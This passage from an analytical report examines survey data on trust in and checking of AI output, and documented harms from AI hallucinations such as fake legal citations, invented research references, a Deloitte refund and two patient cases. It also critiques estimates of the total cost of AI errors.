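People also appear to check AI output inconsistently at work. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, the main findings include that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% figure measures behaviour, which is more useful here than a question about trust, but it doesn't show how often people do this or for what. It is sensible to use an unchecked AI suggestion for the title of a presentation, but not for a dose or deadline.

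#### Checking by education

None of these results on checking is broken down by education. One obstacle is small groups, as in Yun and Bickmore's survey, where only 40 people had 12 or fewer years of schooling. If this group used chatbots for health as often as everyone else, it would account for eight or nine of the 63 users, too few to compare with other groups.

A national poll could do better, but it would need to be large. Suppose 42% of users with a high school education or less never follow up on health advice from AI, compared with 32% of graduates. Researchers would need about 360 users in each group to detect that gap by the usual statistical standard. Since 23% of people with no more than a high school education use chatbots for health, pollsters would have to interview about 1,600 of them to find 360 users. Combining two or three existing polls that used the same question would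 be cheaper.

Browsing records would be better still, because they don't depend on memory. Researchers could compare how often graduates and non-graduates open another page after seeing an AI summary for the same kinds of searches. They would have to count visits to any relevant site, not just clicks on the links Google provides.

### Why trust figures disagree

The share of people who trust AI information ranges from 6% to more than half, depending on the survey. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so they mostly don't contradict one another.

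| Survey | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who have seen AI search summaries | They trust them at least somewhat | 53% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | The same people | They trust them a lot | 6% |
| Simon and colleagues, mid-2025 | People in six countries who saw an AI search answer in the past week | They trust such answers | 50% |
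| Simon and colleagues, mid-2025 | Everyone in the same survey | They trust ChatGPT | 29% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Everyone in a survey of 48 countries and territories | They trust news from chatbots | 20% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Those who use chatbots for news | They trust news from chatbots | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | US adults who get health information from chatbots | It is highly accurate | 18% |
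| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | US adults who use chatbots for health | It is extremely or very helpful | 47% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Everyone in a survey of 47 countries | They are willing to trust AI systems | 46% |

Much of the spread comes from whether a survey covers users or everyone. The Reuters Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford, found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust it, compared with 17% of those who don't. About 10% of its respondents were users, so trust in the whole sample was

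0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% = 4.4% + 15.3% ≈ 20%.

Non-users make up most of the sample, so the 20% mainly reflects the opinions of people with little or no experience of getting news from a chatbot.

Trust figures for particular products have a similar problem, because people can't trust a product they haven't heard of. Simon and colleagues report how many people trust each chatbot and how many had never heard of it, so readers can calculate trust among those who had heard of it.

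| | Trust it, out of everyone | Have heard of it | Trust it, out of those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 73% | 40% |
| Gemini | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| Copilot | 12% | 32% | 38% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 46% | 26% |

ChatGPT seems to be trusted more than twice as much as Copilot, almost entirely because more people know of it. Among people who know of each assistant, only Meta AI's level of trust differs noticeably from the others.

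The wording of a survey question matters as much as the sample. Americans who use chatbots for health were far more willing to call the information helpful than accurate. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 47% chose a stronger answer than "somewhat helpful", 48% chose "somewhat helpful", and only 5% said the information wasn't helpful. The 18% figure for accuracy and the 47% figure for helpfulness come from different surveys eight months apart, but people can reasonably hold both opinions, since a list of questions to ask a doctor is helpful even if one item is wrong.

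The answer options in a survey can also affect its results. Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had seen AI search summaries had at least some trust in them, and 46% had little or none. Simon and colleagues let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted such answers. In their US sample, a similar 49% trusted the answers, but only 24% distrusted them. Most people who chose the middle option would probably have said "not much" if it hadn't been available. A headline about distrust of AI could therefore report either 46% or 24% for the same country in the same summer.

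Attitudes to AI also differ between countries, so an average over 47 countries is a poor guide to any one of them. In Simon and colleagues' survey, trust in AI search answers ranged from 40% in the UK to 60% in Japan. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that trust in AI is highest in emerging economies, and that Australians were the least likely of any nationality to believe its benefits outweigh its risks, at 30%.

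### Trust by education

In these surveys, education seems to affect what people like about AI information more than whether they believe it. Among Americans who get health information from chatbots, those with more formal education were more likely to call it convenient and easy to understand, but Pew Research Center reports no such difference for accuracy. Of all these users, 18% called the information highly accurate, and 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate. Among people who get health information from doctors and other providers, 65% called it highly accurate.

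People may believe an answer because they find it easy to understand, but the surveys don't test this. Understanding the answer easily could just as well help them notice that it doesn't match what their doctor told them.

Among Americans who have seen AI search summaries, 63% of those with upper incomes have at least some trust in them, compared with 53% of those with middle incomes and 50% of those with lower incomes. These figures don't show that graduates trust the summaries more, even though graduates earn more on average. If, for example, older graduates with high incomes trusted AI and younger graduates with low incomes did not, trust could rise with income and be unrelated to education.

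The only direct comparison concerns errors that people notice. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that about half of those who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. There were no major differences by education, but 59% of users under 30 said this, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over.

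It would be wrong to conclude from this that graduates are no better at spotting errors. The number of errors that a person notices is

errors noticed = answers read × share false × share of false answers recognized.

A graduate who reads twice as many answers as someone with less schooling, but recognizes false ones half as often, would notice the same number of errors. The same reasoning applies to age. Younger users may be more alert, read more AI news, or be more inclined to call true news false.

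When users were asked how hard it is to tell what is true in news from chatbots, 33% said it was difficult, 24% said it was easy and 42% weren't sure, which suggests that many don't know how well they do it. In KFF's 2026 poll, most people who used AI or social media for health information were confident that they could tell true from false, and few took steps to verify the information. An earlier KFF poll found that most US adults were not confident that they could tell true from false in information from chatbots. Opinion may have changed since, but the earlier poll also included people who never use chatbots. Confidence is also weak evidence of skill, because people accept many wrong answers in experiments.

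### Does low trust go with low use?

People who trust chatbots less generally use them less. About 22% of people who trust news from chatbots use them for news, compared with about 7% of everyone else, according to a calculation from the Reuters Institute's figures. Countries with higher trust also have higher use. Use is higher, too, among people with a more positive attitude to AI in general. In June 2026, 60% of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned than excited.

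Frequent users are the most trusting of all. Among Americans who get health information from chatbots often, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who get it sometimes or rarely. Several things could produce this gap:

- People who trust chatbots choose to use them, and those who doubt them stop. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, worries about accuracy were among the main reasons people gave for not using chatbots, after a lack of interest.
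- Experience may show people that most answers are right, or teach them which questions a chatbot handles well.
- People may count every error they didn't notice as a correct answer, so their trust grows even if the chatbot doesn't deserve it.

A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question the same people several times and see whether trust rises before use or after it. To tell whether that trust was deserved, they would also have to check the answers those people received.

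The link between trust and use is loose enough that neither is a good substitute for the other. Fewer than one in four people who trust news from chatbots use it, and 56% of those who use it don't say that they trust it. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone who was willing to trust AI also used it regularly, that leaves at least

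66% − 46% = 20%

of people who use AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

Groups that use AI more don't always view it more favourably. In Simon and colleagues' survey, more people trusted ChatGPT in Japan (31%) than in the US (27%), but fewer used a generative AI tool weekly (26% compared with 36%). Within the US, adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (two-thirds do), yet 48% of them think AI will have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% to 39% of older groups.

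The relationship between trusting AI and using it probably depends on whether people have to seek the AI out. The Reuters Institute found that trust and use are more closely related for chatbots than for social media, and suggests that this is because people open chatbots deliberately but come across news on social media by accident. Search summaries are more like social media, because they appear above the search results even for people who distrust them. Distrust therefore protects people less from errors in search summaries than from errors in chatbots, which they can choose not to open.

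### What people can't report about themselves

People aren't always sure whether they are using AI. Simon and colleagues asked respondents whether they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, and 19% didn't know. In France, 29% said they had, even though Google, which handles about 89% of searches there, had not yet launched its AI Overviews in the country. Some of the 29% may have used another search engine or counted a chatbot as one, while others probably mistook an ordinary search feature for AI. If similar mistakes are common elsewhere, survey estimates of how many people see AI answers are unreliable.

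People with little schooling are also hard to survey. Simon and colleagues warn that online panels include too many well-educated, politically active people and too few who are rarely online, a group that tends to be older, poorer and less educated. Pew Research Center reduces this problem by recruiting people at randomly chosen home addresses, interviewing some by phone and giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. But after refusals and dropouts at every stage, its cumulative response rate in June 2026 was 3%. Weighting can correct the share of people who left school early, but those who agree to answer surveys may still use AI more or less than those who refuse.

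The 56% who reported making mistakes at work because of AI could only report the mistakes they had noticed, so workers who check AI output more carefully may report more mistakes.

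## Documented harm from false AI statements

Courts, journals and hospitals sometimes record both a false statement and its consequences. Their files can therefore show that a particular error did harm, but not how often such harm occurs, because similar cases may have gone unrecorded.

### Invented cases in court filings

Invented court decisions are easy to detect because anyone can look up a citation. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research on an injury claim against an airline, and their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake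 decision.

This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented, usually fake citations, as well as some in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed.

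The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

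New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

Some of the decline may only reflect delays in finding decisions. The four counts add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622, from 712 to 2,334, over roughly the same period. If the counts go by the date of the decision, about 230 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin found late. The figures for recent months will probably also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

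Fake citations are also the easiest legal errors to catch, because a free search tool will expose a case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI-written briefs that relied on decisions a court had since set aside, or needlessly conceded points. AI can also cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, which only a careful reader will notice. These less obvious errors could therefore become more common without adding much to the database.

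#### What the errors cost

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer. Four dated from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Only 158 had a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 entries, while others record only a warning. According to ComplexDiscovery, the largest fine from a federal appeals court was $30,000.

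These sums are a poor measure of the harm. Some include the other side's legal fees, and courts also punish lawyers for what they do after someone finds the error. In one case that Vaquill cites, *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court set the penalty at $2,500 but wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The sums also leave out the judge's wasted time and the loss to a client whose lawyer made a worthless argument.

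People who represent themselves in court can lose their case for citing invented decisions. A court in Maine dismissed one such person's complaint for this reason and ordered them to pay the other side's costs. It is often unclear, though, whether the invented citations changed the outcome. A man in Western Australia cited nonexistent decisions in his appeal, but the court found no merit in his other arguments either.

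#### Lawyers compared with people who represent themselves

By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries (59%) involved people representing themselves, and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Looking up cases is part of a lawyer's training, so the split offers a rough comparison between people with and without professional training. The 587 entries are enough to show that training doesn't prevent overreliance. The larger number for self-represented people doesn't show that they are more prone to it, because the number of entries for each group is

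filings × share written with AI × share of those with invented material × share of those that a court writes about.

Only the third term says much about how carefully each group checks what AI produces, and the database gives none of the four.

Researchers have partial figures for the first. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analyzed about 2.8 million US federal civil cases. After the release of ChatGPT, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter, up from 4,152, and plaintiffs with one filed 30,637. If the proportions were the same in all US courts, self-represented people would appear in the database

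(885 / 6,423) ÷ (587 / 30,637) ≈ 7

times as often per case as lawyers. That is a much wider gap than the raw counts suggest, but the two sources don't match well. The database also includes state courts, appeals and defendants, and one case can produce dozens of filings.

The share written with AI is harder to measure. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a detector flagged 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If self-represented people used AI for half of their filings and lawyers for a tenth, the sevenfold gap would shrink to a factor of 7 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.4 per AI-assisted filing.

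Courts may also treat fake citations differently depending on who files them. A judge might write at length about one from a lawyer, because lawyers have professional duties, but ignore one from someone without a lawyer.

Even a proper rate would not isolate the effect of schooling. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that self-represented people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Some may be highly educated in other fields. Cohen-Sasson found that the rise in self-representation doesn't closely track which groups have the least money for a lawyer.

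### Invented references in research papers

Most people who write research papers have spent many years in education, and some of them cite papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the largest count so far. They searched for each title in two large databases of scholarly work, removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

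Some real references fail such a search because of a misprint or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't treat every missing title as an invention. They used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline:

invented references ≈ all references × (share without a match now − baseline share without a match).

By August 2025, 0.39% of references in papers on arXiv, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed, were invented. The share was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and 1.91%, or about one in 52, on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. In 2025, an estimated 146,932 invented references entered the four archives studied, assuming that the trend continued after August.

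The true number may be higher because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title that other authors copied could have been counted as real. The researchers also found a growning number of references in Google Scholar that led to no real publication, so an author who searches for an invented title may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

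*GhostCite* (2026), a smaller count, found a lower rate, flagging 2,530 of about 2.2 million references (0.12%) in papers from leading AI and computer security conferences. But the papers go back to 2020, before ChatGPT, and some of the flagged references may be ordinary errors. *GhostCite* also tested 13 language models, which invented between 14% and 95% of references. The far lower rates in published papers suggest that most authors either find their references in other ways or remove the invented ones.

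Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from an early online version to journal publication, and 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Less experienced researchers cited more invented references. On arXiv, papers with invented references had last-named authors with 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27%. Newer researchers may know the literature less well and so overlook more invented references, but they may also ask AI for references more often. The study can't separate these explanations, and it compares researchers with one another, not with people who left school early.

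The extent of the harm from invented citations is largely unknown. Readers lose time looking for papers that don't exist, and unsupported claims may appear to have evidence. Zhao and colleagues didn't trace any bad decisions to these citations.

### A report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025. Paoli (2025) reports that it cited research papers that don't exist and attributed a made-up quote to a federal court judgment.

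A welfare academic found the errors, which neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had caught before publication. Emails released by the department show that a media enquiry brought the academic's concerns to officials. The enquiry listed works that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Someone who knows the literature can spot a strange title at once, but an official who doesn't would have to search for every reference.

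After press coverage in August, the Department of Finance asked Deloitte about the footnotes. Deloitte (2025) apologized in October and refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract that CFO Dive valued at about A$440,000. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a later report from another large consulting firm that contained many AI fabrications.

The errors cost Deloitte the refund, but that doesn't show they harmed jobseekers. To show harm, someone would need to find a decision about the penalties that relied on one of the false references.

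### Two patients

Doctors have published accounts of patients who came to harm after consulting ChatGPT. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a man in his sixties who had double vision after a heart procedure. The doctor who performed it told him the symptom was harmless, but he should see a doctor or go to the emergency department if it came back.

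It did come back, and he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that they were and that they usually went away soon. He stayed at home for about another 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He left the hospital after two days without lasting damage.

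ChatGPT's reply was misleading mainly because it didn't mention stroke. It also included advice to inform his doctor, which the man didn't follow. He had already thought of stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, the answer was yes, with advice to seek care immediately. The title's "caused by ChatGPT" is too strong, since a doctor's reassurance and the patient's own hopes also contributed to the delay.

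The second patient suffered more serious harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide. He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

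The man had studied nutrition in college, which inspired the experiment. His education may have given him the confidence to change his diet but not enough knowledge to see the danger. He didn't ask a doctor, who would have been very unlikely to suggest bromide.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so exactly what ChatGPT told him is unknown. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the original answer may have been true in a context that the patient ignored. As with the first patient, the danger came largely from information the answer left out.

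### Whose losses leave a record

If a woman applying for a heating grant misses the deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, the agency will record only that her application was late. She may not tell anyone about the chatbot, or may assume that she misread the date. By contrast, when a lawyer cites a case invented by a chatbot, the other side has good reason to check it, and the judge may describe the error in a public decision.

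Differences in how often harm is recorded can make a rarer kind of harm look more common. Suppose, for illustration, that false AI statements harm 100 legal clients and 10,000 households in a year. If courts record 40% of the legal cases and doctors or journalists report 0.1% of the household cases, the records will contain 40 legal cases and 10 household cases. Legal cases will then make up 80% of known cases but only about 1% of all cases.

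Private losses mostly become public when they are dramatic or someone sues. A person who lost $500 probably wouldn't sue, and a journal probably wouldn't publish the case. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit, which alleges that he delayed treatment because of ChatGPT and then had a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that ChatGPT isn't a substitute for medical care.

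Incident databases draw heavily on the news, so they favor the kinds of cases that the news covers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists a father in Ireland who put off seeing a doctor after ChatGPT told him that his sore throat was unlikely to be cancer. He later learned that he had advanced esophageal cancer. In the OECD's entry, *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), the explanation of why the case counts as an incident is labeled as written by AI. The summary doesn't establish whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome.

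News reports also mix harm from false statements with other kinds of harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press stories, found that the most common reports concerned suicidal thoughts and behavior, often alongside emotional dependence on a chatbot. The review warns that these accounts come from journalists and families, not from validated measurements. Successes are documented even less often than harms, because the news seldom covers a patient who goes to the hospital in time on a chatbot's advice.

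Researchers can avoid much of this bias by starting with the AI's answers instead of the injuries. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers AI advice to clinicians in African primary care. Reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% in total. About 4.5% of all responses were therefore both potentially harmful and apparently adopted at least in part. These figures measure reliance by trained staff, not injuries to patients. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* confirms that direct evidence of injuries is scarce in general.

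Lawyers, researchers, consultants and clinicians have all relied on false or dangerous AI output, so schooling doesn't prevent overreliance. But these cases are not enough to tell whether people with more or less education suffer more harm, because the professions with the most schooling also keep the best records, and most records of private losses don't include the person's education.

Researchers could compare how often lawyers and self-represented people cite invented cases by drawing random samples of court briefs from each group and looking up every citation. Briefs from before ChatGPT would provide a baseline for ordinary mistakes, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. If 1% of briefs in one group and 0.5% in the other contained an invented case, about 4,700 briefs from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hicks describes a free tool that can check all the citations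 in a brief against more than 18 million, so much of the checking could be automated.

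## Estimates of the total harm

Most losses from false AI statements go unrecorded, so people who publish totals estimate them instead of adding up known cases. They multiply a number of searches by an error rate, or a number of employees by a number of hours, and sometimes multiply the result by a price. Each step involves an assumption, and changing one can make the result several times larger or smaller.

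### Wrong answers per hour

The best-known total is that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The New York Times published it in April 2026, in an article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. It combines Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year with Oumi's finding that about 9% of Overviews gave the wrong answer to a test question. A year has 8,760 hours, so Google handles about

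5 trillion / 8,760 ≈ 571 million searches an hour.

If every search produced an Overview and 9% of Overviews were wrong, there would be

571 million × 0.09 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour.

TechSpot estimates more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, using an error rate of about 10%. But many searches produce no Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumes that half of searches produce one and estimates 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. All three results fit the phrase "tens of millions", so the arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are less certain.

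Companies that track Google's results disagree about how many searches show an Overview. Of the figures below, Semrush's for November and BrightEdge's come from SQ Magazine. Peec AI's come from EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel*, and those for July come from Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

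| Tracking company | Month | Searches with an Overview | Wrong answers an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | November 2025 | 16% | 8 million |
| BrightEdge | February 2026 | 48% | 25 million |
| Peec AI | April 2026 | 87% | 45 million |
| Similarweb | July 2026 | 43% | 22 million |
| Semrush | July 2026 | 48% | 25 million |

Much of the disagreement arises because the companies sample different searches. Peec AI looked only at searches by people who seemed to want to buy something. Semrush's November figure covers more than 10 million search terms, most of which people type fewer than 100 times a month. A share of terms can differ greatly from a share of searches, because one popular term may account for more searches than thousands of rare ones. For mid-2026, Chandler's assumption of one half looks slightly high but reasonable.

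The 9% error rate is a bigger problem. News reports say that Oumi ran 4,326 searches, but it could assess only 1,609 of the later Overviews. With a sample that large, the margin of sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The error rate depends more on which questions remain in the sample. Across all the Overviews Oumi assessed in each round, the share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%. On the 158 questions it could compare in both rounds, the share fell from 11% to 6%. If Google tends to withhold Overviews that are likely to be wrong, Oumi's repeated searches would also have turned up some that ordinary users seldom see.

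The SimpleQA questions were also hard by design. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that a question was included only if it made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 give a false answer. Many real searches are much easier, and some, such as a search for a shop's website, hardly involve a factual question. With Overviews on half of all searches, an error rate of 3% would mean about 9 million wrong answers an hour, and a rate of 1% would mean about 3 million.

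Nobody outside Google can say which rate is right, but OpenAI has published error rates from its own traffic, which EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* collects. In August 2025, 11.6% of answers from GPT-5's main version had at least one major factual error even with web access, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. In a later test, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had a factual error with web access. So the error rate on real questions isn't necessarily as low as 1%. But chatbot answers are often longer than Overviews. OpenAI's model grader also agreed with human assessors only 75% of the time, so many of these errors could be false alarms. OpenAI warns that results on its deliberately difficult prompts "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how common errors are in actual use, and the same warning applies to SimpleQA.

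#### What the ordinary results would have said

A wrong Overview does harm only if the person would otherwise have been better informed. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an Overview that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Without the Overview, Punwasi would have had the right information at once. The wrong answer counts towards the total, although it apparently misled no one because Punwasi noticed the contradiction.

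The ordinary results can be wrong too. An Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the date, a travel blog with inexact information and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Someone who read those pages instead might also have settled on 1987.

Suppose Overviews are wrong on 9 of 100 searches. If people relying on the ordinary results would have been wrong on 3, Overviews add 6 errors. If those people would have been wrong on 11, Overviews remove 2. Both cases are compatible with Oumi's result, so the hourly figure can't show whether Overviews leave people better or worse informed.

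Chandler's figure of 225 billion wrong answers a year is about 19 billion a month. Google's Overviews had 2 billion monthly users in July 2025, so each user would get an average of about nine wrong answers a month, or one every three days. Some of these would be about things that matter to the user, but the nine also include Overviews that nobody reads.

### The $67 billion figure

Monetary estimates are harder to check. The most popular is that AI hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. The entrepreneur Nova Spivack was already repeating it on 24 May 2025. In *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, Spivack (2025) credits a 2025 report by the website AllAboutAI but doesn't explain who lost the money, what counted as a loss or how the total was calculated. Spivack first calls the sum losses "attributed to" hallucinations and later "documented losses", which is a much stronger claim.

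Later accounts made the origin harder to see:

- Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year* credits AllAboutAI and gives no method. Four Dots is a marketing agency, and the page advertises its product Suprmind, in which five AI models check one another.
- Parekh, in *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, credits research compiled by Four Dots and doesn't mention AllAboutAI when introducing the figure.
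- ViviScape adds a forecast of $112 billion for 2025, two-thirds more than the year before.
- Ghani, a finance manager writing in an accountancy body's magazine in August 2026, attributes $67 billion to "multiple studies".

All of these repeat one number, so they don't independently confirm it. Without a method, there is no way to tell whether the figure is too high or too low, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of how much harm AI does.

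It also fits badly with a figure that often appears beside it. Four Dots and ViviScape both say that checking AI output costs about $14,200 per employee a year. At that price, $67.4 billion would pay for checking by

67.4 billion / 14,200 ≈ 4.7 million employees,

which is a tiny number for the whole world. Either the total leaves out the cost of checking, or at least one of the figures is badly wrong.

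Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a demonstration, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*. This loss alone exceeds the supposed global total for 2024, but it reflects investors' revised view of Google's prospects and doesn't measure the harm to people who believed the false statement.

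### Estimates based on working time

Surveys of employees at least make it possible to see how the researchers reached their totals. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees about "workslop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work that people pass on to colleagues. Forty percent had come across it in the past month, and they spent just under two hours dealing with each piece. From these hours and the salaries that respondents reported, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a month for each employee affected, and over $9 million a year for an organization of 10,000 people. The second figure follows from the first, apart from rounding:

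10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million.

That is about $900 a year per employee, one-sixteenth of the $14,200 in the other estimate. It is the better figure because its assumptions are visible, but it has weaknesses. Respondents had to remember how long they spent, and workslop includes work that is vague or incomplete but contains nothing false. The calculation also doesn't subtract the time the sender saved by using AI.

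An estimate for the UK is far larger. Onrec reports a survey by the company UnlikelyAI. Respondents said employees in their organization spend an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing what it produces. UnlikelyAI applied the second figure to the workforce of all organizations with at least 250 employees and estimated a cost of more than £29 billion a year in wages. At £20 an hour and 52 weeks a year, that would be 2.5 hours a week for about 11 million people. Respondents were guessing about their colleagues, and multiplying by millions of workers turns a small exaggeration into a large error. If the real average were one hour, the total would fall to about £12 billion.

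Both surveys measure the cost of dealing with AI output, but most of the harm from believing false statements comes from errors that nobody catches. A company whose staff never checked anything would have no checking costs, so it would look better in such a survey than a careful competitor. The totals also can't be used to estimate the harm to people outside work, such as the woman who misses a grant deadline, because no company records their lost time as a cost.

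### Who bears the cost

None of these totals separates people by education. An invented example can show what such an estimate would depend on:

harm per head = share who use AI × false answers per user × acceptance rate × cost per error.

Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other people use AI. Each user receives 300 answers a year, of which 5%, or 15, are false. Graduates accept 70% of the false answers and other users accept 85%. The acceptance rates are guesses.

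| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI × acceptance rate | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 |
| Errors adopted a year, per user | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Errors adopted a year, per head | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Errors adopted a year, among 40 graduates and 60 others | 252 | 306 |

Graduates adopt more errors per person than non-graduates do, but fewer per AI user. In a population with 40 graduates for every 60 non-graduates, the non-graduates adopt more errors in total because there are more of them. Which group AI misleads more can therefore depend on whether one counts errors per user, per person or in total.

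The ranking by harm depends on the cost of each error as well. If an error costs everyone $10, graduates lose $63 a year per head and the others lose $51. If it costs the others $15, they lose about $77. They lose more than graduates whenever an error costs them at least

0.42 / 0.34 ≈ 1.24

times as much. A difference of that size is easy to imagine. People with little money are the ones who apply for heating grants, so a false deadline may cost them $500 and cost a richer person nothing. Even when the sum is the same, it takes a larger share of a small income.

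Expert help can reverse the ranking even if uncorrected errors are equally harmful to both groups. Suppose a doctor, lawyer or well-informed friend corrects 40% of the errors that graduates adopt, but only 20% of those that other people adopt, before the errors do harm. The uncorrected share is then 0.42 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25 for graduates and 0.34 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27 for the others.

Real usage figures would change the threshold. Multiplying Pew Research Center's figures for health use (44% of graduates and 23% of people with no more than a high school education) by the same invented acceptance rates gives 0.31 and 0.20. An error would then have to do about 1.6 times as much harm in the less educated group for that group to be harmed more overall.

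The formula is also limited because it assigns the harm to whoever believes the error. A lawyer's false belief may cause a client to lose a case, and a clinician's may injure a patient. Most professionals have degrees, so some of the errors that graduates believe harm people with much less schooling.

### Setting benefits against losses

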